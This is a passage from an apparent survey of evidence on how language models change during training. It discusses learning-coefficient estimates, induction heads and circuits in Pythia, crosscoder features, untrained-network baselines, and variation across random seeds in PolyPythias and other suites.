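| a² + b² | a disc of area πε | 1 |
| a² | a strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | a strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the second row, the loss does not depend on b, so only one parameter counts. If a model develops a mechanism that requires more parameters to have precise values, the coefficient should rise, even if nobody knows what the mechanism is.

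Exact values are hard to derive even for very simple networks, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes, so researchers estimate them by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula:

λ̂ = nβ × [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

Here w* is the checkpoint's parameters and L is the loss. The average is over nearby parameter settings w, which a sampling program draws with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The researcher chooses nβ, which sets how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss, and γ, which sets how strongly it is held near the checkpoint. The program generates the samples by taking small gradient steps with added random noise. If the loss is nearly flat around the checkpoint, it rises little across the samples, and the estimate is low.

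Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate in two small transformers, a language model and a model that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. In both, training divided into distinct periods based on how the coefficient was changing, and these periods coincided with significant changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. The coefficient is therefore a promising way to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely. The results are weaker evidence for the title's claim that degeneracy drives development, since changes that coincide may have a common cause. They also don't show whether larger models go through the same periods.

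The estimate is harder to interpret during training than at the end. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that the estimate makes sense as an approximation to the true coefficient near a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may not be near one. The sampling program can then find settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative, although the true coefficient is never negative.

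The sampling can also go wrong unnoticed. *From Global to Local* (2025) estimated coefficients for individual attention heads at several checkpoints and warns that the standard method can produce plausible but inaccurate values. A version that adapts its step size to each parameter gave more consistent results and failed visibly when its steps were too large, instead of returning a wrong number. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used small models, which made it practical to search for settings at which the estimate no longer depended on step size. It then ran eight sampling sequences of 4,000 steps each and discarded the first 2,500 from every sequence.

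That much sampling takes a lot of compute for a large network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used two sequences of only 160 steps for each attention head in one set of tests, and included the early steps in the average. It calibrated the settings on attention heads at one checkpoint and adjusted them by hand for larger parts of the model. With nβ fixed at 1.77, it used a γ of 0.012 for a single head and 0.1 for the whole model.

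These choices affect the estimate. If the loss rises as cx² at a distance x along some direction, that direction adds nβc / (2nβc + γ) to the estimate. A direction with c = 0.01 would therefore add 0.37 with the settings for a single head but only 0.13 with the settings for the whole model. Similarly, if researchers had to use a larger γ for a larger model, its estimate would be too low relative to a smaller model's.

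## Evidence from circuits and learned features

Researchers study what a network has learned to do by looking for parts with an identifiable function. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the vectors it computes while processing text) that has a recognisable meaning, such as "this word is a plural noun".

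In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits for a few simple tasks form after training on similar amounts of text. The circuit that researchers have followed most closely works in much the same way at every size that learns the task, although the attention heads in it change during training. There is less evidence on learned features, and most of it comes from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

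### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "A B … A", it makes B more probable. Take the input "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. At every position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that position. Continuing the pattern takes two heads in different layers:

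1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each word to the word before it and copies that word's identity. The vector at "sat" now contains the information that the previous word was "cat".
2. At the final "cat", the induction head's query matches positions where the previous word was "cat". Most of its attention therefore goes to "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the final position, which raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

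An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head's keys depend on the output of the earlier head.

The mechanism works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. During the second copy, they measured the share of each head's attention that went to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy, which would be 1 for a perfect induction head.

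### The transition early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant how much better a model predicts once it has more of a text to go on:

in-context learning = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

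In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same at every model size. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump there.

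The models' predictions also changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models got much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name appeared again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from small models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning turned out to depend on induction heads. They also trained models in which every head could blend a position's key with the key before it:

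new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

In a modified architecture, each attention head blends a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. This blending does the job of the earlier-layer head that an induction head normally needs, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in training in deeper ones.

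The team rated its own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence is mainly that the two changes happen at the same time. The team had only 15 checkpoints for each of these models and did not remove any heads from them. Both changes might also result from something more general that the models learn then, such as how to use one layer's output in another. The difference between the losses on the two tokens stays at 0.4, but both losses keep falling, so the mechanism may still be changing.

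Model size has surprisingly little effect on when induction heads form, possibly because the timing depends on the length of the training sequences. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer with a minimal task. This time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would quadruple it. All Pythia sizes train on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which would fit their similar timing, but nobody has shown that the result carries over to full language models.

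Pythia's output matrix reorganises at about the same time, so He and colleagues warn that a date based on a model's outputs may partly reflect when that matrix changed. This problem affects the difference in loss but not the induction score, which uses only attention weights.

### Other heads, and in-context learning that fades

In-context learning more often means doing a task from a few examples in the prompt, and induction heads seem to matter much less for that. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which they found by giving a model examples with shuffled answers and replacing one head's output with its average output on examples with correct answers. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the right answer more probable.

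The researchers then disabled up to 20 per cent of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks. The two groups of heads hardly overlap, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so the researchers left the top 2 per cent of one kind intact while disabling the other. With this control, disabling induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

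In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of attention head mattered about equally. This comparison is weak because the model has only 48 heads, so the top 2 per cent is a single head.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier results. When Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning by the difference in loss instead of by accuracy, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models. The two measures depend on different heads, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

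The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In all seven Pythia models tested, induction heads appeared near step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads near step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). These steps are approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints. Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but none of the final induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the more complex function-vector mechanism develop. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and confirming the hypothesis would require an experiment that prevents induction heads from forming.

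Accuracy on the tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Disabling heads in a fully trained model cannot show which heads contributed to accuracy at that earlier point, because the heads that matter can change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found such a change in a small transformer trained on an artificial labelling task. Cutting the direct link between the first-layer heads and the output lowered the trained model's accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, but at earlier checkpoints those heads helped reduce the loss.

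In-context learning can disappear with more training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images, three of them from the same class as the image to be labelled. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the label from a matching example or memorise each class's label. To find out which it did, the researchers randomly assigned the classes new labels, so that only copying would work.

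Singh and colleagues trained models for up to 50 million steps and found that they learned to copy but later lost the ability, even as their training loss kept falling. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps. Models with more layers lost the ability at a similar rate. The decline was slower when the data had more classes or when some classes were much more common than others, and penalising large parameter values seemed to prevent it.

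Pythia shows no such decline on Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, where average accuracy rose throughout training at every size tested. That makes sense, because Singh's models could memorise 1,600 classes, whereas ordinary text keeps introducing new names and patterns. Singh's result is a good reason to test for fading in models trained for much longer than Pythia, but it is not evidence that fading happens in them.

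### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia on four tasks.

| Task | Input | Preferred continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
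| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

A circuit here is the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that reproduces at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task. To test a candidate circuit, the researchers run the model on the normal input but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from an altered input, such as one in which Mary gives John the drink. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the candidate circuit is enough for the task. Most circuits are small, often with under 5 per cent of the model's connections.

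The team measured performance in models up to 12B and looked for circuits in models from 70M to 2.8B. Above a certain size, larger models did not need less text to learn the tasks. On the indirect-object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same rate as the 160M model. The attention heads most important for the tasks also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

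Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time these heads take to form limits how fast even a large model can learn the task. They also see support for the quantization hypothesis, which in its simple version predicts that small and large models learn each skill after the same number of tokens. Differences in learning rate could also explain the similar timing. A larger model might need fewer examples at the same learning rate, but Pythia-12B's peak rate is a fifth of Pythia-160M's, so it may learn less from each example.

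The indirect-object circuit works in three stages. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

To check whether this algorithm changed during training, the team disrupted the circuit's heads at each stage and compared the effect with disrupting every head that could have fed into the next stage. The circuit's heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70 per cent at the last stage. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable in all the models from 160M to 2.8B. Pythia-70M never learned the task, and Pythia-160M learned it without using duplicate-token heads.

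The heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Near the end of training, the model's main successor head lost this behaviour just as another head gained it. Performance did not drop, so other heads must have compensated. A description of what a particular head does at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at the next, even if the description of the algorithm still holds.

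The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from one model family, 70 example sentences and a single task that a 160M-parameter model can learn. As Tigges and colleagues point out, harder tasks may have several solutions, and large models might use different ones from small models.

The team also reports that larger models have larger and steadier circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in a circuit was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. With only six model sizes, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance, so only the greater-than correlation is convincing.

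Steadiness here is the number of parts that two checkpoints' circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. Replacing one part lowers this ratio from 1 to 9/11, or 0.82, in a circuit of 10 parts, but only to 0.98 in a circuit of 100. This may explain part of the extra steadiness of larger circuits.

### Following features with a crosscoder

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers can find features by contrasting two kinds of input, as with the persona directions in the later section on traits, or they can train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector using a few features from a dictionary of thousands. But autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn different dictionaries, so feature 500 in one has no particular connection to feature 500 in another.

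A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Let x_c be the activation vector for a token at checkpoint c. The crosscoder combines the vectors from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds each vector using directions specific to its checkpoint:

rebuilt x_c = Σᵢ fᵢ × d_c,ᵢ + b_c

Here d_c,ᵢ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and b_c is a constant vector. Training minimises

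Σ_c ‖x_c − rebuilt x_c‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ × ‖d_c,ᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features, so a feature has a long direction only at checkpoints where it reduces those errors. If a feature's direction has length 0 at an early checkpoint and length 2 at a later one, the feature appeared in between.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints around the point where accuracy on subject–verb agreement rises from chance to over 90 per cent, which happens between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. To find the features that matter for this task, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share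 of a feature's total effect, ignoring signs. The table gives some examples from Pythia-1B.

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

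Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models start with features for particular word pieces and gradually build more abstract ones. The example features fit this conclusion, but they are only a selection, and people interpreted each one by reading the text that activated it most.

The shares also don't measure the size of an effect, so a feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others would have a share of 1 at that checkpoint. A low share doesn't mean that a feature has disappeared. The "man" feature has almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but matters again at 286 billion, so the model may have kept it and used other features for a while.

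Crosscoders also lose some information. Replacing a model's real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. That is a small increase for this kind of method, but the missing information could still be important, because the final losses of Mircea and colleagues' 144M and 472M models differed by only 0.19.

He et al. provide some evidence on larger models. Their dictionary of shared directions in the output matrix is also a crosscoder, trained on weights rather than activations. They took part of its design from Ge et al., who had trained a crosscoder on activations from 800 million tokens. In this design, a feature counts as active for a token at a given checkpoint only if its contribution there exceeds a learned threshold, so a feature can become active or inactive partway through training.

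In Pythia-160M and 1B, some features peaked early and faded, some persisted and others emerged late. Nearly all of Pythia-6.9B's features persisted, while most of OLMo 2 7B's emerged late. These differences are hard to attribute to model size, because the proportions also changed with the size and sparsity of the dictionary and with the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of the features faded early, but excluding the checkpoints before step 256 reduced this to 0.02 per cent. Many of the features that fade early may therefore be remnants of the model's random starting state.

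Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much of a layer a model needs to make its predictions. At eight checkpoints of seven models, including Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, they split each layer's activations into candidate directions, kept a weighted selection and ran the rest of the model on only that selection. Typically, 6.6 per cent of the candidates were enough to keep the predictions nearly unchanged, whereas rebuilding the activations took 73 per cent. Most of the variation in a layer therefore has little to do with the next prediction. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that removing the ten strongest directions did not hurt Pythia-1B on science questions.

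The study does not establish when any concept appears, despite its title. Bernas and colleagues did not set a threshold for when a selection becomes sufficient or follow individual directions from one checkpoint to the next. In the Pythia models, the selections disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, possibly because early predictions depend mostly on word frequency and are easy to preserve.

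Pythia-410M's predictions changed less than Pythia-70M's in 93 per cent of matched comparisons, and Pythia-410M needed a smaller share of the candidate directions in 79 per cent. But wider models have more candidate directions, so a smaller share can still be a larger number of directions in Pythia-410M.

### Structure in untrained networks

The main objection to these methods is that they can find plausible structure in a network that has learned nothing. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produced plausible features in randomly initialised models. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced an output.

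A dictionary trained on an untrained model's activations can contain interpretable features because the text itself has structure. The model gives each token its own fixed random vector, so the dictionary could easily contain a feature for "man" even though the model has learned nothing about men. Features for single tokens are therefore weak evidence of learning. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people is better evidence, because random vectors would not group those words together.

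Pythia's public step-0 checkpoints make it easy to check for this problem by applying the same method to the untrained model. He et al. did this when they tested for word categories in Pythia-160M's output matrix. Median accuracy was 0.499 at step 0, about chance, and 0.874 at the end of training. They counted a category as learned only if its accuracy stayed at least 0.05 above its step-0 level for three checkpoints in a row.

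The step-0 comparison can't rule out that a trained model has learned only how common each word is. He and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on properties such as word frequency and length. Early in training, this classifier predicted some categories well, and the output matrix outperformed it on the median category only from step 512. They also made artificial categories from shuffled labels and from random groups of similar tokens. By step 1,000, each of the 35 real categories scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

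Even structure that training produces may be useless to the model. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of input. Later studies found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, although studying them had once seemed a promising way to interpret networks.

Researchers can test whether a feature matters by removing it and comparing the damage with that from removing similar random features. He et al. did this for verb agreement by combining Pythia-1B's internal vectors from step 1,000 with a reconstruction of the final output matrix. Accuracy was 90 per cent with all features, 49 per cent (about chance) without the eight most important ones, and 93 per cent without eight random ones. This is strong evidence that the eight important features carry the verb-agreement distinction in the combined system. It does not show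 that the model was using them at step 1,000, because this combination never existed during training.

Removing a part from a checkpoint also can't show whether the model needed that part to learn something later. To test this, researchers have to change the training, as Angelica Chen and colleagues did when they suppressed syntactic attention.

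## Evidence from repeated runs with different random seeds

Two training runs with the same recipe produce different models if their seeds differ, because the seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training text. In models with up to 410 million parameters, repeated runs mostly go through the same stages at about the same steps. But the resulting models answer many questions differently, and occasionally a run goes wrong. A model barely large enough to learn a skill learns it in only some runs. Developers trained most of the larger models discussed in earlier sections only once, so differences between them may partly be due to chance.

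### Why one run per size is not enough

Suppose a 1B model scores 3 points higher than a 410M model, with one run of each. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ at both sizes, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If σ is 1 point, this is 1.4 points, and the gap is probably real. If σ is 3 points, it is 4.2 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Estimating σ requires repeated runs, and averaging ten runs per size also reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.45σ.

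A steady trend across many model sizes is better evidence that size matters than a gap between two models, because chance would rarely put eight models in order of size. Comparing sizes is less useful for explaining patterns that every size shares. All the original Pythia models trained on the same batches in the same order, so if they all learn something at step 1,000, the cause could be the particular text they had just trained on. Runs with a different data order can test this.

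MultiBERTs (Sellam et al., 2022) was an early precedent for this design. It has 25 training runs of BERT, a network that fills in missing words, but only five include intermediate checkpoints. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues had released ten GPT-2 runs across two model sizes, with 600 checkpoints per run.

### Ten runs at each small size

PolyPythias, which EleutherAI released in 2025, adds nine training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for about 7,000 new checkpoints. All the runs use the same recipe, but each has its own starting parameters and batches. The 160M model also has three runs that change only the data and three that change only the starting parameters.

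Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order may produce most of the variation in loss that comes from changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared sets of five runs of a 300M model. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. These estimates are rough because each comes from only five runs.

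In PolyPythias, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the 410M model. Larger models consistently did better, except on tests where every size scored at chance. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, so the late decline of small Pythia models is not specific to one seed. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel layers cause this decline, but all these runs use parallel layers, so comparing them cannot show whether that is true.

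The runs agreed much less on individual answers. EleutherAI compared each run with the original one using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. κ probably peaked early because barely trained models all tend to choose the same wrong answers.

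Scores on tests of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. The team attributes this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Either way, if two models of different sizes are each trained with only one seed, a difference in their scores is weak evidence that size affects bias.

The team also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read seven linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the models' internal vectors. At every size, probe scores began to rise near step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The score trajectories of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, which the team takes as evidence that the development of small models predicts that of large ones. But each trajectory joined the scores for all seven properties into one series. If some properties are easy to read at every size and others are hard, the correlation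 will be high even if models of different sizes learn at different times.

The directions that the probes used changed most between checkpoints near the end of the learning-rate warm-up, and changed less as the rate fell. Agreement between seeds doesn't explain the timing of these changes. All the runs share the same learning-rate schedule, which may account for part of their similarity.

### Runs that converge and then diverge

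Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the runs' full predictions for the next token. They measured the difference between two runs, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

The sum covers every token s that could come next, and d is 0 if both runs give the same probabilities. A comparison of five PolyPythias seeds per size on 4,662 tokens of text showed four phases.

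| Steps | Difference between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | steady | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | close to overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | context begins to matter |
| After 2,000 | falls slowly, and faster in larger models | context matters more |

Loss fell almost throughout training, so the runs became better predictors even while they were becoming less alike. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started, but they had started out similar, because untrained models all give every token about the same probability. Runs agreed most on common words and function words, while their predictions for rare words ended further apart than they began.

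The five seeds for the 410M model include one of its two failed runs, which probably makes that size look less consistent than it usually is. Without that run, the result that larger models grow more alike would then be clearer. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning-rate warm-up, which ends during the third phase, may have affected the rapid early changes. The MultiBERTs models showed the same late divergence and slow reconvergence, but they have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000 to test the earlier phases.

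### Failed runs and maps of training

To find failed runs, EleutherAI looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that size and test. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had such scores, and only those two runs had sudden spikes in their training loss. The method could miss other failures. If two of ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight are identical, each failure lies no more than two standard deviations from the average, however low it scores.

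The team then drew a map of each run with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence into states that nobody has labelled in advance. It works as follows:

1. Compute 14 statistics of the parameters at every checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and put them on a common scale.
2. Assume that each checkpoint belongs to one of five states. Every state has typical values for the statistics and a probability of being followed by each of the others.
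3. Start with a guess and estimate how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state. Use these estimates to update the typical values and probabilities, and repeat until they stop improving.
4. Label every checkpoint with a state and draw an arrow for each move between states.

In the normal runs, the map is a straight line from state 0 to state 4. The table gives the average training step at which each move between states occurs, excluding the two failed runs.

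| Model | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

For models up to 160M parameters, the timing was consistent between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. At 410M, the standard deviation was over 20,000 steps for the first three moves. These moves may not be rapid changes, because the method has to divide even a gradual path into five parts. The similar timing of the last two moves at every size may be due to this forced division or to the shared learning-rate schedule.

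The failed runs entered state 2 early, skipped state 3 and later went back to earlier states, when their scores dropped sharply. Their maps differed from those of the other runs well before their scores did, which could help a developer decide whether to stop a run. But predicting final scores from a partial map required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, and stopping a run by then would save little compute.

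With complete maps, the number of checkpoints in each state accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the 410M runs' final scores. This is less impressive than it looks because the regression mainly had to separate one bad run from nine others. Going by the fitted scores, seed 4 ended about 2.8 standard deviations below average and seed 3 only about 0.6, so seed 4 alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variance. Maps based on states learned from the 31M, 70M or 160M models did almost as well, but the team still fitted the regression to the final scores of the same ten 410M runs. The result therefore suggests that failure looks similar across sizes, but not that small models can be used to predict when a large one will fail.

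### Outcomes in two clusters

When a model is barely large enough to learn a skill, the random seed can determine whether it does. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success.

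Suppose that failed runs always score 5 per cent and successful runs always score 85.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | One run per size | Another run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 10% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| 20M | 30% | 29% | 5% | 85% |
| 40M | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| 80M | 70% | 61% | 85% | 85% |
| 160M | 90% | 77% | 85% | 85% |

The average rises by 16 points at each size, although no run ever scores near 45. Someone with one run per size might see a sudden jump at 80M, or a skill that appears at 20M, then disappears and comes back at larger sizes. Averaging could also hide sudden changes during training. If every run learns a skill suddenly but at a different step, the average over runs rises gradually. This is an extrapolation, because the study varied model size and data, not training step.

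The researchers also trained small models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per size. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the rules, models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but which one depended on the seed.

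The evidence from realistic language models is weaker. The researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the last attention layer and output matrix of each with random values, then trained them on news text mixed with 10 per cent exam questions. The copies' scores formed two clusters, one near zero, from copies that had not learned the answer format, and one at or above chance. All copies of the 1.5B model scored at about chance or better. But the copies of each model shared nearly all their training history, so they were not independent pretraining runs.

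Pretraining loss did not split into clusters, so it would not reveal which runs had failed. Testing only a few seeds may also miss the failures. If a fifth of all runs fail, three runs will all succeed about half the time. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues also point out that averaging over seeds treats differences between runs as noise. They cite work in which such clusters had different internal mechanisms, so the average may not describe any actual model.

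### Repeated runs of larger models

For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 corpora, with three seeds, and saved over 30,000 checkpoints. The open project Marin has trained larger models in its Delphi series. According to the model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the release includes intermediate checkpoints and several seeds for some of the larger training budgets.

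Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared three Delphi seeds per size from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, along with Pythia and DataDecide models. They measured disagreement as the fall in loss from combining the runs' predictions, and found that it shrinks slowly with model size N:

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

In these suites γ is between 0.14 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has 27 to 37 per cent less disagreement between seeds. Disagreement was not tracked through training, because the learning rate was still changing at the intermediate checkpoints.

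They also tested branching several runs from one checkpoint instead of repeating each run in full, which takes more compute. In small models that predict text byte by byte, runs that shared the first half of training had about 63 per cent less disagreement than independent runs, according to the fitted formula. Branching therefore understates the effect of chance, and the Qwen experiment probably does too.

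Benchmark scores can still vary widely in larger models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3B model on 100 billion tokens differed widely in accuracy on many tests, although perplexity was fairly stable. Accuracies varied substantially even when the runs used the same data order. With three seeds at 3 billion parameters, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the average over ten benchmarks varied by only about 0.5 points, but a small effect on grammar changed sign between seeds.

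### Which findings hold across seeds

| Finding | Runs behind it |
|---|---|
| Predictions approach word frequencies before they use context | five per size, up to 410M |
| In-context learning, measured by loss, improves near step 2,000 | five per size, up to 410M |
| Small Pythia models get worse late in training | ten per size, up to 160M |
| Internal vectors gain most of their linguistic information between steps 1,000 and 10,000 | ten per size, up to 410M |
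| Models learn 91 simple tasks in a similar order | one per model, from several families |
| Smaller models reveal only part of what a 12B model will memorise | one per size |
| The advantage on common numbers grows most in the 2.8B and 12B models | one per size |

The shared learning order is better supported than the table suggests. The model families differ in seed, data and recipe, so their agreement can't be due to chance in a single run. Their disagreements are hard to interpret without repeated runs. For example, OLMo 2 1B and 13B learned the tasks in somewhat different orders, but we can't tell how much of that difference comes from size.

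Pythia also has no repeated runs with different seeds above 410M. Each larger size has a second run on deduplicated text, so a pattern found in both runs is unlikely to be chance, but a difference between them could come from the data. It is also unclear from the smaller models how much the larger ones would vary. Disagreement between seeds shrinks slowly with size, but the two failed runs and the least regular timing both occurred at 410M, the largest size with repeats. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 to 56 per cent.

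Random variation between runs may explain an exception at one or two of Pythia's sizes, but it is less likely to explain a regular trend across all of them. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that the 6.9B and 12B models learned the indirect-object task slowly, which may be due to chance in those two runs rather than to model size.

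## Evidence from experiments that change training

Comparing released checkpoints shows when a model changed, but not what would have happened if its training had been different. To find that out, researchers alter the training and compare the result with a run that lacks the alteration:

effect of the change = score with the change − score without it

In their study of memorisation, Lesci and colleagues had to estimate how Pythia would have scored on certain passages without training on them, because nobody had trained that version of the model. An experiment can measure this score directly by adding a training run that leaves the passages out. Ideally, both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same batches in the same order, apart from the researchers' change, so any difference between them comes from that change.

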